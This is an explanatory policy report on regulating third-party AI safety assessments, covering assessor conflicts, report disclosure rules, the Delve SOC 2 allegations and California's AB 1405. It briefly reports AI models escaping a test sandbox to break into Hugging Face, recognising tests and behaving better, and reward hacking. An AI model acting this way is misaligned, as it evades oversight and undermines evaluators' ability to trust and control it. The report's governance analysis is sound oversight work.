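# Regulating paid third-party AI safety audits and assessments

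## What AI safety assessors sell, who pays them and who relies on their reports

In a third-party AI safety assessment, an outside body (the assessor) examines an AI system, or the company that builds it (the developer), and reports what it finds. The developer usually chooses the assessor, settles the terms and pays at least part of the cost. Customers, investors, insurers, courts and government agencies may then act on the report without having commissioned it, and are therefore called relying parties.

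AI safety assessment is a young trade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as of December 2025. Developers took part voluntarily, most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user, and the rest worked under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues judged that full auditing of "frontier" developers (those with the most capable models), with deep access to internal information and checks against agreed standards, did not yet exist. A year later, several developers have let outside staff into their offices, and the White House has endorsed the practice.

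### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People in the field use these words loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two thirds proposed or theorised a method instead of applying an existing one. They also note that much work called an audit lacks the independent oversight that the word implies in other industries. A regulator has reason to insist on precise use, because each word leads readers to expect something different.

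An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests how capable models are in biology, since a very capable one might help somebody build a biological weapon. The result is a measurement under stated conditions. It depends heavily on elicitation, the effort the tester puts into drawing out the model's full ability or its worst behaviour. Weak elicitation produces a low score that can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

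An audit checks a developer's conduct or controls against a stated rule or standard and reaches a conclusion. Outside the frontier companies, for example, New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires employers that use such a tool to have an independent auditor examine it for bias. The rule limits how useful the audit can be. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the New York law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

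Certification is a statement or mark indicating that a product or organisation meets a standard. In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such a certificate covers policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk, not how Claude behaves.

Accreditation, one level higher, is a formal finding that an assessor is competent. Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body. The Board examines Schellman and Schellman examines Anthropic's management system, but neither examination requires testing a model. Brundage and colleagues could only propose an accreditation scheme for assessors of frontier developers, with tiers and specialist endorsements.

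Reports of the same kind can also differ in how much the assessor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. At the first, the assessor relies on what the developer supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the fourth, the assessor has checked enough to rule out material deception by the developer. They place the best existing work at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

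### The sellers

Specialist evaluation groups, most of them nonprofits, do most of the outside testing of frontier models. The best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. These groups are small but growing fast. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit maker of industry benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 within the year.

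These groups are skilled at testing models but have no power to compel access or time. The clearest case in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) is SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for assessors' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit but got only four. Money can also be short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted a tester who would have had to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test hacking ability responsibly. Even well-funded tests have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results are hard to carry over from the test setting to any other, and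 some models now recognise a test and may behave better because of it.

Accounting and consulting firms have large staffs and long experience checking claims against records. Financial auditing has shown that outsiders can review highly sensitive material under confidentiality. But it also failed at Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as warnings about auditors who draw most of their revenue from a few big clients. Records alone will not reveal whether a model has hidden abilities, so these firms have to hire or buy technical expertise. Accenture has it in Faculty, its specialist AI business. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded assessor, meaning an assessor whose staff work inside the developer. Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest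 in either firm's press release.

Software-compliance firms sell subscriptions. Their programs collect logs, settings and policy documents from a customer's systems and arrange them for an auditor, most often for a SOC 2 report, a report on a service company's security controls that only a licensed accounting firm may sign. The software can show that a control was switched on. It cannot say whether the control would stop a misbehaving model, and the seller is not supposed to write the auditor's opinion. (Delve, a start-up in this trade, faced accusations in 2026 of misleading customers about their compliance.)

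Certification bodies are the oldest of the four groups. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace the German TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Certification works well when the standard is settled and the certified object doesn't change. AI standards are not yet settled, and AI systems still change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer's changes can make an assessor's accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

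Government institutes do similar work without selling it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

### One assessment from contract to publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on November 13, 2026, describes the terms of one engagement in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff are to work on site at OpenAI and review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure that scores it).

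OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing cost and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI gives the team access to a handful of models, including at least one that it uses only internally; the raw reasoning those models produce before they answer; a large number of past test transcripts; and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has committed to publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

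Transluce has editorial control of the report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any result about internal-only models. This second restriction is more serious because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce may say publicly that a restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

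Both organisations announced the pilot in November, before there were any findings to report, so any reassurance the announcement gave the public was not based on any.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then published a joint version after the developers approved what it could disclose. The public version opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, it withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. Its evidence included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated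 R&D" section* (2026). Outsiders have to rely on METR's word about whether those five passages mattered.

Other contracts give assessors less freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described a contract that can bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic plans three tiers of assessors, and those in the lowest need approval to publish at all, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is in the highest tier and does not need approval.

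### A service whose quality the relying party cannot see

Economists call a service a credence good when the customer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in a 1973 paper on fraud. Car repair is the usual example, because a driver whose car runs again never learns whether the old part needed replacing. Sellers of such services can charge for work they did poorly or not at all, and the risk of losing repeat business deters them only weakly.

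Safety assessment has the same defect, and later events seldom reveal which assessors were careful. Suppose one assessor spends 20 days trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, another spends four, and both report finding none. To a hospital choosing a supplier, the two reports may look alike. If no harm follows, both assessors seem to have been right. If harm does follow, the second assessor may still be able to argue that the developer has since changed the model or that the harm was outside the scope of the test.

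A developer that pays for a shallow assessment may gain from it, through sales, a faster release or a stronger position in a later lawsuit, while the loss falls on people who never saw the contract. This differs from a bad car repair, which harms the driver who paid for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that government agencies could rely on a sound audit when buying AI systems, insurers could use it to set terms, and a company could offer it as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. A poor report mistaken for a sound one would undermine each of these uses. It would also let careless developers make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost.

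In the client-pays model, the examined party chooses and pays the examiner. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but concedes part of the point. Its own announcement called pooled or government funding preferable, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

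Refusing fees reduces an assessor's dependence on developers but doesn't end it. METR is funded by donations, yet it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind that state's two 2026 laws on assessors, says assessors have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

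Developers have reason to want accurate findings because their own failures harm them, and the problems they fixed after government testers found them are evidence of this. Assessors that depend on their reputations also have reason to be accurate. But a developer may want accurate findings for its own use without wanting the public to read them. Pressure to please the paying developer therefore probably affects the scope, wording and redaction of a report more than the testing itself, and those are also the parts that people relying on the report are least able to check.

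### Why demand rose in 2026

A break-in by AI agents changed the market for safety assessments. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production machines and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the breach two days later. It then brought in two METR employees and a contractor to work on the post-mortem, for which METR says it took no payment.

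The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, so an assessment timed to a public launch would have missed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some assessors now want to test models during training.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On September 29 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord as four layers of control, the third of which is an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks whether the developer's internal controls work. President Trump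 called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight.

In the same months, California and Illinois passed new statutes, and members of Congress introduced bills that would give assessors an official role. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. Much of the new demand therefore depends on companies' promises, and the same companies choose who will check those promises.

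### Who could police the assessors

No single authority has the job. Several existing bodies hold a piece of it.

- The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive commercial claims, whether an assessor makes them about its service or a developer about its result, though its statute largely exempts true nonprofits.
- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law there and since 2025 has been able to fine companies without first going to court.
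- State attorneys general enforce their own consumer-protection statutes, and California's is already suing OpenAI over what he calls a loss of control of its models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.
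- State accountancy boards license accountants and can withdraw the licence, which gives them a hold on accounting firms and none on an evaluation group without licensed accountants.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.
- Accreditors such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board, or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can suspend a certification body that does poor work, provided that it sought accreditation in the first place.

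## How reports mislead and what a report must state

An assessment report can mislead without containing a false sentence. The assessor may have tested too little, or tested well but not explained how, and the developer may quote the result as if it covered more than it did. Relying parties usually see only the report, if they see anything, so a rule about what it must state is among the cheapest tools a regulator has. Such a rule works best against omissions and least well against fabrication, because an assessor willing to report tests that nobody ran can also make up the supporting details.

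### Invented or copied evidence: the Delve case

Delve was founded in 2023 to sell software that prepares companies for audits of their security and privacy controls. The accusations against it mostly concern SOC 2 reports. In a proper SOC 2 engagement, the company being audited describes its own systems and lists its controls, such as training staff or deleting a departed customer's data. An independent accountant then designs a test for each control, records the result and writes the overall opinion. The audited company's customers rely on the accountant's tests, results and opinion.

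In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that anyone could open a Google spreadsheet linking to their draft reports and that Delve was writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, replied that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that the claims about the audits were false. In March 2026 a former client published a long analysis of the leaked files under a pseudonym, with help from staff at other client companies.

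According to DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had the same sentence about scanning software on devices. That count doesn't measure how alike the whole reports were. The sentence appears in the part where a company describes itself, and shared boilerplate there is weaker evidence than repetition in the accountant's parts. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period of months. In the accountant's parts, all 259 listed the same four controls as impossible to test because nothing had happened to trigger them. For that to be true, none of these companies could have had a security incident, a significant change of key staff or a departing customer during the period its report covered.

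According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the tests, their results and the auditor's opinion before the clients had described their systems or signed anything. One draft had another audit firm's cover but the licence number of Accorp, the firm DeepDelver says signed most of the SOC 2 reports. In the pairs DeepDelver compared, the final report differed from the draft only by a digital signature. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked security training as complete for employees who had done none.

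DeepDelver alleges that Accorp and the certification firm Gradient handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months and signed whatever Delve gave them. Delve had presented its auditors as American, but DeepDelver traced both firms to India, with mailboxes and virtual offices in the United States. It also says a Gradient director offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, its international counterpart, for less than $2,000.

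Delve denies fabrication. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it described itself as an automation platform and said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributed the shared wording to standard control lists and auditors' templates, and called its pre-filled minutes starting points for customers to edit. Kaushik was more contrite in the later *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, conceding that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted any automation that touched audit work. He also alleged that the source was not a whistleblower but an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data. Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which a hired expert tries to break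 into the customer's systems. None of the three statements names an audit firm or answers the specific allegations against Accorp and Gradient.

Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was its own, that it linked to draft reports and that reports shared much of their wording. Delve says customers edit a draft before the auditors test anything, so the main question is whether those drafts already contained test results. Standard control lists would explain why hundreds of companies claim the same controls, but not test results written before any testing. DeepDelver posted the files so that others could check them, which makes the accusation more credible. But DeepDelver is anonymous and aggrieved, which weakens it, as does the admission that their own company adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet about false answers to customers.

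No court or regulator appears to have made a finding on any of this. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company from its public directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Investors can part with a company for many reasons, and Delve's co-founder described the removal as "parting ways". The closest thing to an official response came from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 work and runs a peer review programme in which accountants inspect one another's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert that the programme sent to its reviewers in May. According to the alert, a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to judge a firm. Where reviewers see warning signs, such as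 implausibly short timelines, they may select about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with one another and the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning they materially fail professional standards, and the firm may have to pay for outside review of its work.

The article does not name Delve, and the Journal had published a warning about "fast and easy" SOC reports on February 1, weeks before DeepDelver's post. The alert shows that the profession treats copied reports as a fault no matter who drafted them, but it is not a finding about Delve.

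Scape, a Delve customer, sought to reassure its own customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* by saying that its controls existed independently of Delve and that its auditor, Accorp, had been through AICPA peer review. Customers could not tell from this whether a reviewer had ever compared two of Accorp's reports.

Two reporting rules would make copying harder. For each test, the assessor should record who ran it, on what date, on which sample and with what outcome, because these facts differ between clients. For an AI evaluation, they include the model's version identifier and the time-stamped transcripts. Someone must also be able to compare several reports by the same assessor, because each of the Delve drafts might have looked ordinary on its own.

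### Reports that mislead without inventing anything

A developer can commission a sound test of whether its model helps people write malicious software, then announce that the model "passed an independent safety assessment". Readers will assume that the assessor looked at other dangers as well. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a similar mistake, judging a whole system and the organisation running it from one component, such as the model alone. DeepDelver alleges that Duos Edge, part of a listed company, stated that its examination covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, although the only tests in its leaked report concerned security.

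A report should state what the assessment left out as well as what it covered, so that readers can see when the scope was narrow. Canada's AI safety institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to specify why they developed a test, which aspect of the system and which risks it addresses, and the contexts to which the results apply. The report should also list what was not tested. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks of frontier AI into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. An assessor could mark each of the four as tested, partly tested or untested, which would take a few lines and leave a developer little room to imply that the assessment covered more than it did.

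Weak elicitation leaves no such visible gap. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model for four working days, although the assessors' own standard suggests at least 20. The result is informative only to readers who know how long the test took. The assessor should therefore report the effort behind a result: working days, the testers' expertise, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, whether its safeguards were on, and any sign that it recognised the test. A regulator need not set a minimum for each. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), government institutes have not settled what evaluators with limited money, staff and time should put first, elicitation included. Assessors can still disclose their effort, which lets readers compare it across assessors.

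Limits on access often begin in the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists controls that a developer may reasonably want: company-managed devices, accounts with minimal privileges, time-limited sessions, escorts, and rules on how assessors store or delete their notes. It also warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility. Both points are right, and readers cannot tell reasonable security from obstruction unless the report states the terms. The report should also include a short log of what the assessor asked for, what the developer refused and which conclusions the refusals weakened. Transluce has promised to publish such a log for its work at OpenAI. The log should cover requests made after the work began, since an agreement can hardly anticipate every form of access an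 assessor will need.

A result reported without its uncertainty can be mistaken for a guarantee. An auditor could write "We found no dangerous behaviour" after 30 attempts or 30,000. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of producing dangerous behaviour, finding none in 300 attempts is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 1 in 100. At that rate, a model that answers a million such requests would misbehave thousands of times. The report should give the number of attempts and a range for the true rate. It should also state doubts that can't be quantified, such as whether the test prompts resemble real ones.

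Developers can also overstate a careful report after the assessor delivers it. SOC 2 had this problem long before Delve. A Type II report confirms that specific controls worked during a set period, and Corporate Compliance Insights notes that it "was never meant to be a security guarantee", though buyers often ask only whether a supplier has one. DeepDelver alleges a cruder version, in which Delve's platform gave clients a public page listing security measures before they had done any of the work. Rules about a report's contents cannot fix this alone, because the exaggeration happens outside the report. Assessors can help by writing a short public summary and requiring by contract that the developer quote only that summary, with a link to the rest of the report. They should also keep the right to correct misquotations publicly. A developer that goes beyond the summary then risks breaking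 both the contract and the ordinary law against deceptive claims.

Unfavourable results can be redacted, or the developer may never release the report. Some secrecy is legitimate. UK AISI and its counterparts abroad want evaluators to be open about methods, but a detailed account of how a tester drew out a dangerous ability could help someone else repeat it. Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of each report: a redacted one for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Readers of the public version need to know where the cuts are, what kind of information each removed, who asked for each cut and whether the assessor's conclusion depends on the missing part. METR's public statement that it withheld nothing important, apart from the exceptions it noted, gives readers some of this information. But a statement like this doesn't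 show whether a developer commissioned three assessments and released only one. A public notice at the start of each assessment would let outsiders see which assessments were never released, much as registries of clinical trials let doctors notice a trial that never reported. The developer would have to agree to the notice in the contract, or the law would have to require it.

Finally, a report can mislead because it is out of date. A developer may update a model, remove a safeguard or connect the system to new tools, and keep citing the assessment of the earlier version. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* gives readers of SOC 2 reports a lawyers' checklist that includes when the testing took place and what has changed since. Both questions are harder to answer for AI because the changes come faster. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and "validity conditions",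 and lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. A report might state, for example, that its conclusion applies to version 4.1 with a given filter switched on. But the developer knows about a change first, and the assessor may have left months earlier, so validity conditions need to be paired with a duty on the developer to report the change and stop citing the result.

### What California's AB 1405 will require

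California has turned some of these entries into law. Governor and legislature completed AB 1405 in September 2026, and from January 1, 2029 only auditors on a state register may sell the audits it covers. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, sets the contents of the report in section 11549.83(d). A registered auditor must give the audited company a report that includes:

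- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with whatever documentation is necessary to show their basis;
- for each deficiency, where appropriate, measures that the auditor believes would reasonably address it;
- whether the company has implemented and followed its internal safety standards and protocols, so far as they fall within the scope;
- the limitations, including matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available;
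- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's requirements.

The limitations entry is the most valuable. An auditor who got four days instead of 20, or never saw the internal model, would find it hard to sign a report that omitted that fact. Auditors must also keep the report and the documentation behind its results for at least ten years, so an investigator could later compare many reports from one firm. This duty may conflict with contracts for embedded work that require assessors to delete their notes or leave them on the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions escrow, in which a third party holds the notes. That looks like the natural way to satisfy both the duty and the contracts.

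The report goes to the audited company, and the section doesn't require anyone to publish it, file it with the state or show it to customers. The limitations entry may therefore never reach the people it would warn. The state agency may obtain information when it investigates a complaint, but a customer who has never seen the report is unlikely to have grounds for one. Six days after the bill became law, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a poorly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A system that lets companies keep reports confidential and cite them selectively would fit that description.

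The law also covers less than its title suggests, because it applies only to audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. It probably doesn't cover voluntary tests of what a model can do, which make up most of the outside work on frontier models. It is more likely to cover an audit of whether a large developer follows the safety framework it must publish under California's frontier AI law.

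A registered auditor with a California accountancy licence or permit automatically satisfies the contents rule if the report addresses the required subject matter and the auditor complies with professional standards, including the AICPA standards that govern SOC 2 reports. An accountant who signs a prewritten report breaches those standards and so would no longer qualify, but someone has to discover the breach first. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants.

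The six entries omit the model version, the dates of testing, the elicitation effort and any range of error. The state agency has until 2029 to adopt regulations that are reasonably necessary to carry out the law. Adding the version and the test dates would be an obvious start. A regulation requiring publication of the report would be harder to defend, since the legislature chose to send it to the audited company.

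### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

Assessors have tried to fix the problem earlier, by setting the terms on which they agree to work. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced that the forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, would release a standard at its public launch. The standard is AEF-1, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites by its full title, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Version 1 dates from December 2025. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, and its other authors include METR staff. They have practical knowledge of testing models, but also an obvious interest in the terms on which they do it.

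AEF-1 is mainly useful to a regulator as a benchmark. If an assessor states that it worked under AEF-1 and lists each departure from it, readers can see whether a developer cut the time short. But the standard is voluntary, and no authority had the power to object when OpenAI gave SecureBio less time. The standard also cannot require a developer to release a report, and good working conditions do not guarantee a good test.

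The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much the assessor took on trust. Moving from the first level to the second requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an examination of risks across the company, not just in one system. Reports would follow a standard structure of scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Developers would have a chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

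A stated level would help a buyer choose between two reports that otherwise look alike. Investigators could also treat a claim of the third or fourth level as a warning sign, since neither was feasible in January 2026 and the assessor should be able to explain what has changed. The level describes confidence in the findings, not safety, so a level-two report can conclude that a system is dangerous. Readers are likely to mistake the level for a safety grade, and developers will be tempted to advertise it as one. The proposal also does not require anyone to publish, and until an outside body checks the levels, assessors will be judging their own thoroughness.

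Set against the eight failures, the California law and the assurance proposal cover different ground:

| Failure | AB 1405 report | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or copied evidence | Documentation behind results; ten-year records | Traceable procedures; less reliance on the company's word at higher levels |
| Scope too narrow for the headline | Scope and objectives | Scope, across four risk categories |
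| Weak elicitation | Only a general duty to follow recognised standards, where they exist | Assessor chooses its own measures and methods |
| Undisclosed limits on access | Material gaps in access and evidence | Assurance level |
| Missing uncertainty | Limitations, with no range of error | Assurance level and reasoning |
| Bold marketing line | No rule on the developer's claims | Results in a form each audience can understand |
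| Withheld or redacted results | Report goes to the audited company only | Redacted public version optional; full version to the board |
| Old report, changed model | Date of signature | Validity conditions; findings lapse when these fail |

Governments have not yet supplied a common report template either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers outside evaluators non-binding guidance on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In discussions, network members thought templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be, given the variety of evaluations. A short compulsory core, with free text for the rest, would be a sensible compromise.

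### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that answers questions about patient records, and advertises it as "independently verified as safe". A regulator would have no clear way to test that claim. "Independently" does not specify who chose and paid the assessor. "Verified" suggests that the assessor confirmed the company's information for itself, which assessors mostly do not do at the first assurance level. "Safe" does not specify a harm, a version or a date, so the company can always reply that it meant something else.

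Here is a version that a regulator could test, with invented details:

> In October 2026, Assessor A tried 300 times to get version 4.1 of our assistant, with its normal safeguards on, to reveal one patient's records to another. No attempt succeeded. That result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 in 100 for attempts of this kind. Assessor A tested no other risk and could not inspect the model's internal workings. We chose and paid Assessor A, and its full report is on our website. We will withdraw this claim if we change the model or its safeguards.

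The regulator can now check each sentence against a record. It can ask Assessor A for the 300 transcripts, check their dates, version identifiers and outcomes, and have someone else repeat a sample. The contract shows who chose and paid the assessor, and the company's release history shows whether hospitals still use version 4.1. The 1-in-100 figure needs the most care because it assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success and that no attempt influenced another. That assumption doesn't hold for a determined intruder who learns from each failure, and the words "attempts of this kind" are meant to keep the company from applying the figure to such an intruder.

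If six sentences won't fit in an advertisement, the company can use one, such as "Assessor A made 300 attempts to extract patient records from version 4.1 in October 2026, and none succeeded", with a link to the rest beside it. A hospital's buyer would still learn which harm was tested, on which version and when, and would know to ask about other harms. If the assessor's files contain only 40 transcripts, or transcripts from version 4.0, the regulator can use them to prove the advertisement false.

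## Deciding who may sell assessments

A government can regulate assessments before any work is done by deciding who may sell them, whereas rules about a report's contents take effect only afterward. Its options range from leaving the market open to having its own staff do the testing.

| Option | Example | Entry test | Who runs it | How an assessor loses its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Most outside testing of frontier models today | None | Nobody, though general consumer law applies | Customers stop buying |
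| Registration | California's AB 1405 | Send in basic information and pay a fee | A state agency | Any violation, after notice and a chance to correct it |
| Voluntary designation | California's SB 813 | Evidence of expertise and independence | The same state agency | Six grounds, most of them forms of misconduct |
| Licence | "Notified bodies" under the EU AI Act | Official review of competence before any work | National authorities, with the European Commission behind them | Failure to keep meeting the entry requirements |
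| Government testing | The UK AI Security Institute; US tests of models' hacking ability | Government hiring | The government | Only if the government moves the work elsewhere |

### Open entry, with and without compulsory buyers

In an open market, anyone may sell an assessment, and the law deals afterwards with sellers who lie. Federal policy favours this arrangement. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them at the September announcement.

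Anthropic has argued for compulsory testing without restrictions on who may enter the market. In June 2026 its chief executive called for a law under which a qualified third party would test the most capable models and the government could block or reverse an unsafe release. Anthropic's accompanying framework asked that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft federal bill that Anthropic later circulated, and that leaked in October, would not require evaluators to hold a licence. Without a licence, the developer would be the first to decide whether an evaluator is qualified.

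From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material deviations from the act, and make recommendations. The act's standard for who is qualified to do this work is much less detailed.

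Requiring developers to buy assessments is risky when it is easy to become an assessor. Developers that hire an assessor by choice usually want something from the work, if only a reputation for care, but those required to hire one may want only the document, and sellers will compete to supply it cheaply. This happened with SOC 2 reports once corporate buyers began to insist on them. Illinois has one advantage over that market because its act covers few developers, all of them prominent, so an implausible auditor would attract notice.

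The UK government has tried to raise the quality of assessments without restricting who may sell them. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it planned a consortium of interested groups to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for professional certification. This costs little, but sellers who ignore it can stay in the market.

### Registration under AB 1405

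From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch. The text that CalMatters reproduces asks little of an applicant:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
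- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure.

The auditor also pays an annual fee, which the agency may not set above the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The statute gives the agency no express ground for refusing a complete application, even from a firm that signs whatever its clients' software produces.

An investigator will get the most from the operating procedure, in which the auditor must name the standards it applies and describe the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. After filing that description, the auditor will find it hard to give a different basis when somebody challenges its advertising. However, the law allows reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets, and some auditors will argue that their methods are trade secrets.

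The agency reviews auditors' competence only after they register. An audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills the job needs, but the statute has the agency investigate after it receives a report of a violation, which members of the public can submit on its website. The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could later make entry harder by regulation.

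The agency may remove an auditor from the registry for any violation, after giving written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the fault or contest the removal. From 2029, removed auditors will lose the right to sell covered audits. But the registration form has no field for a firm's owners or staff, so a removed auditor could return under a new company name. The agency should ask for owners' names from the start.

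Licensed accountants must also register, because the ban applies to any "person", but they can satisfy the act's rules on independence, competence and report contents by following their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures and reports back. The Board has long experience of disciplining professionals, and the profession's code requires competence, but accountants will be judging whether a colleague knew how to test an AI system.

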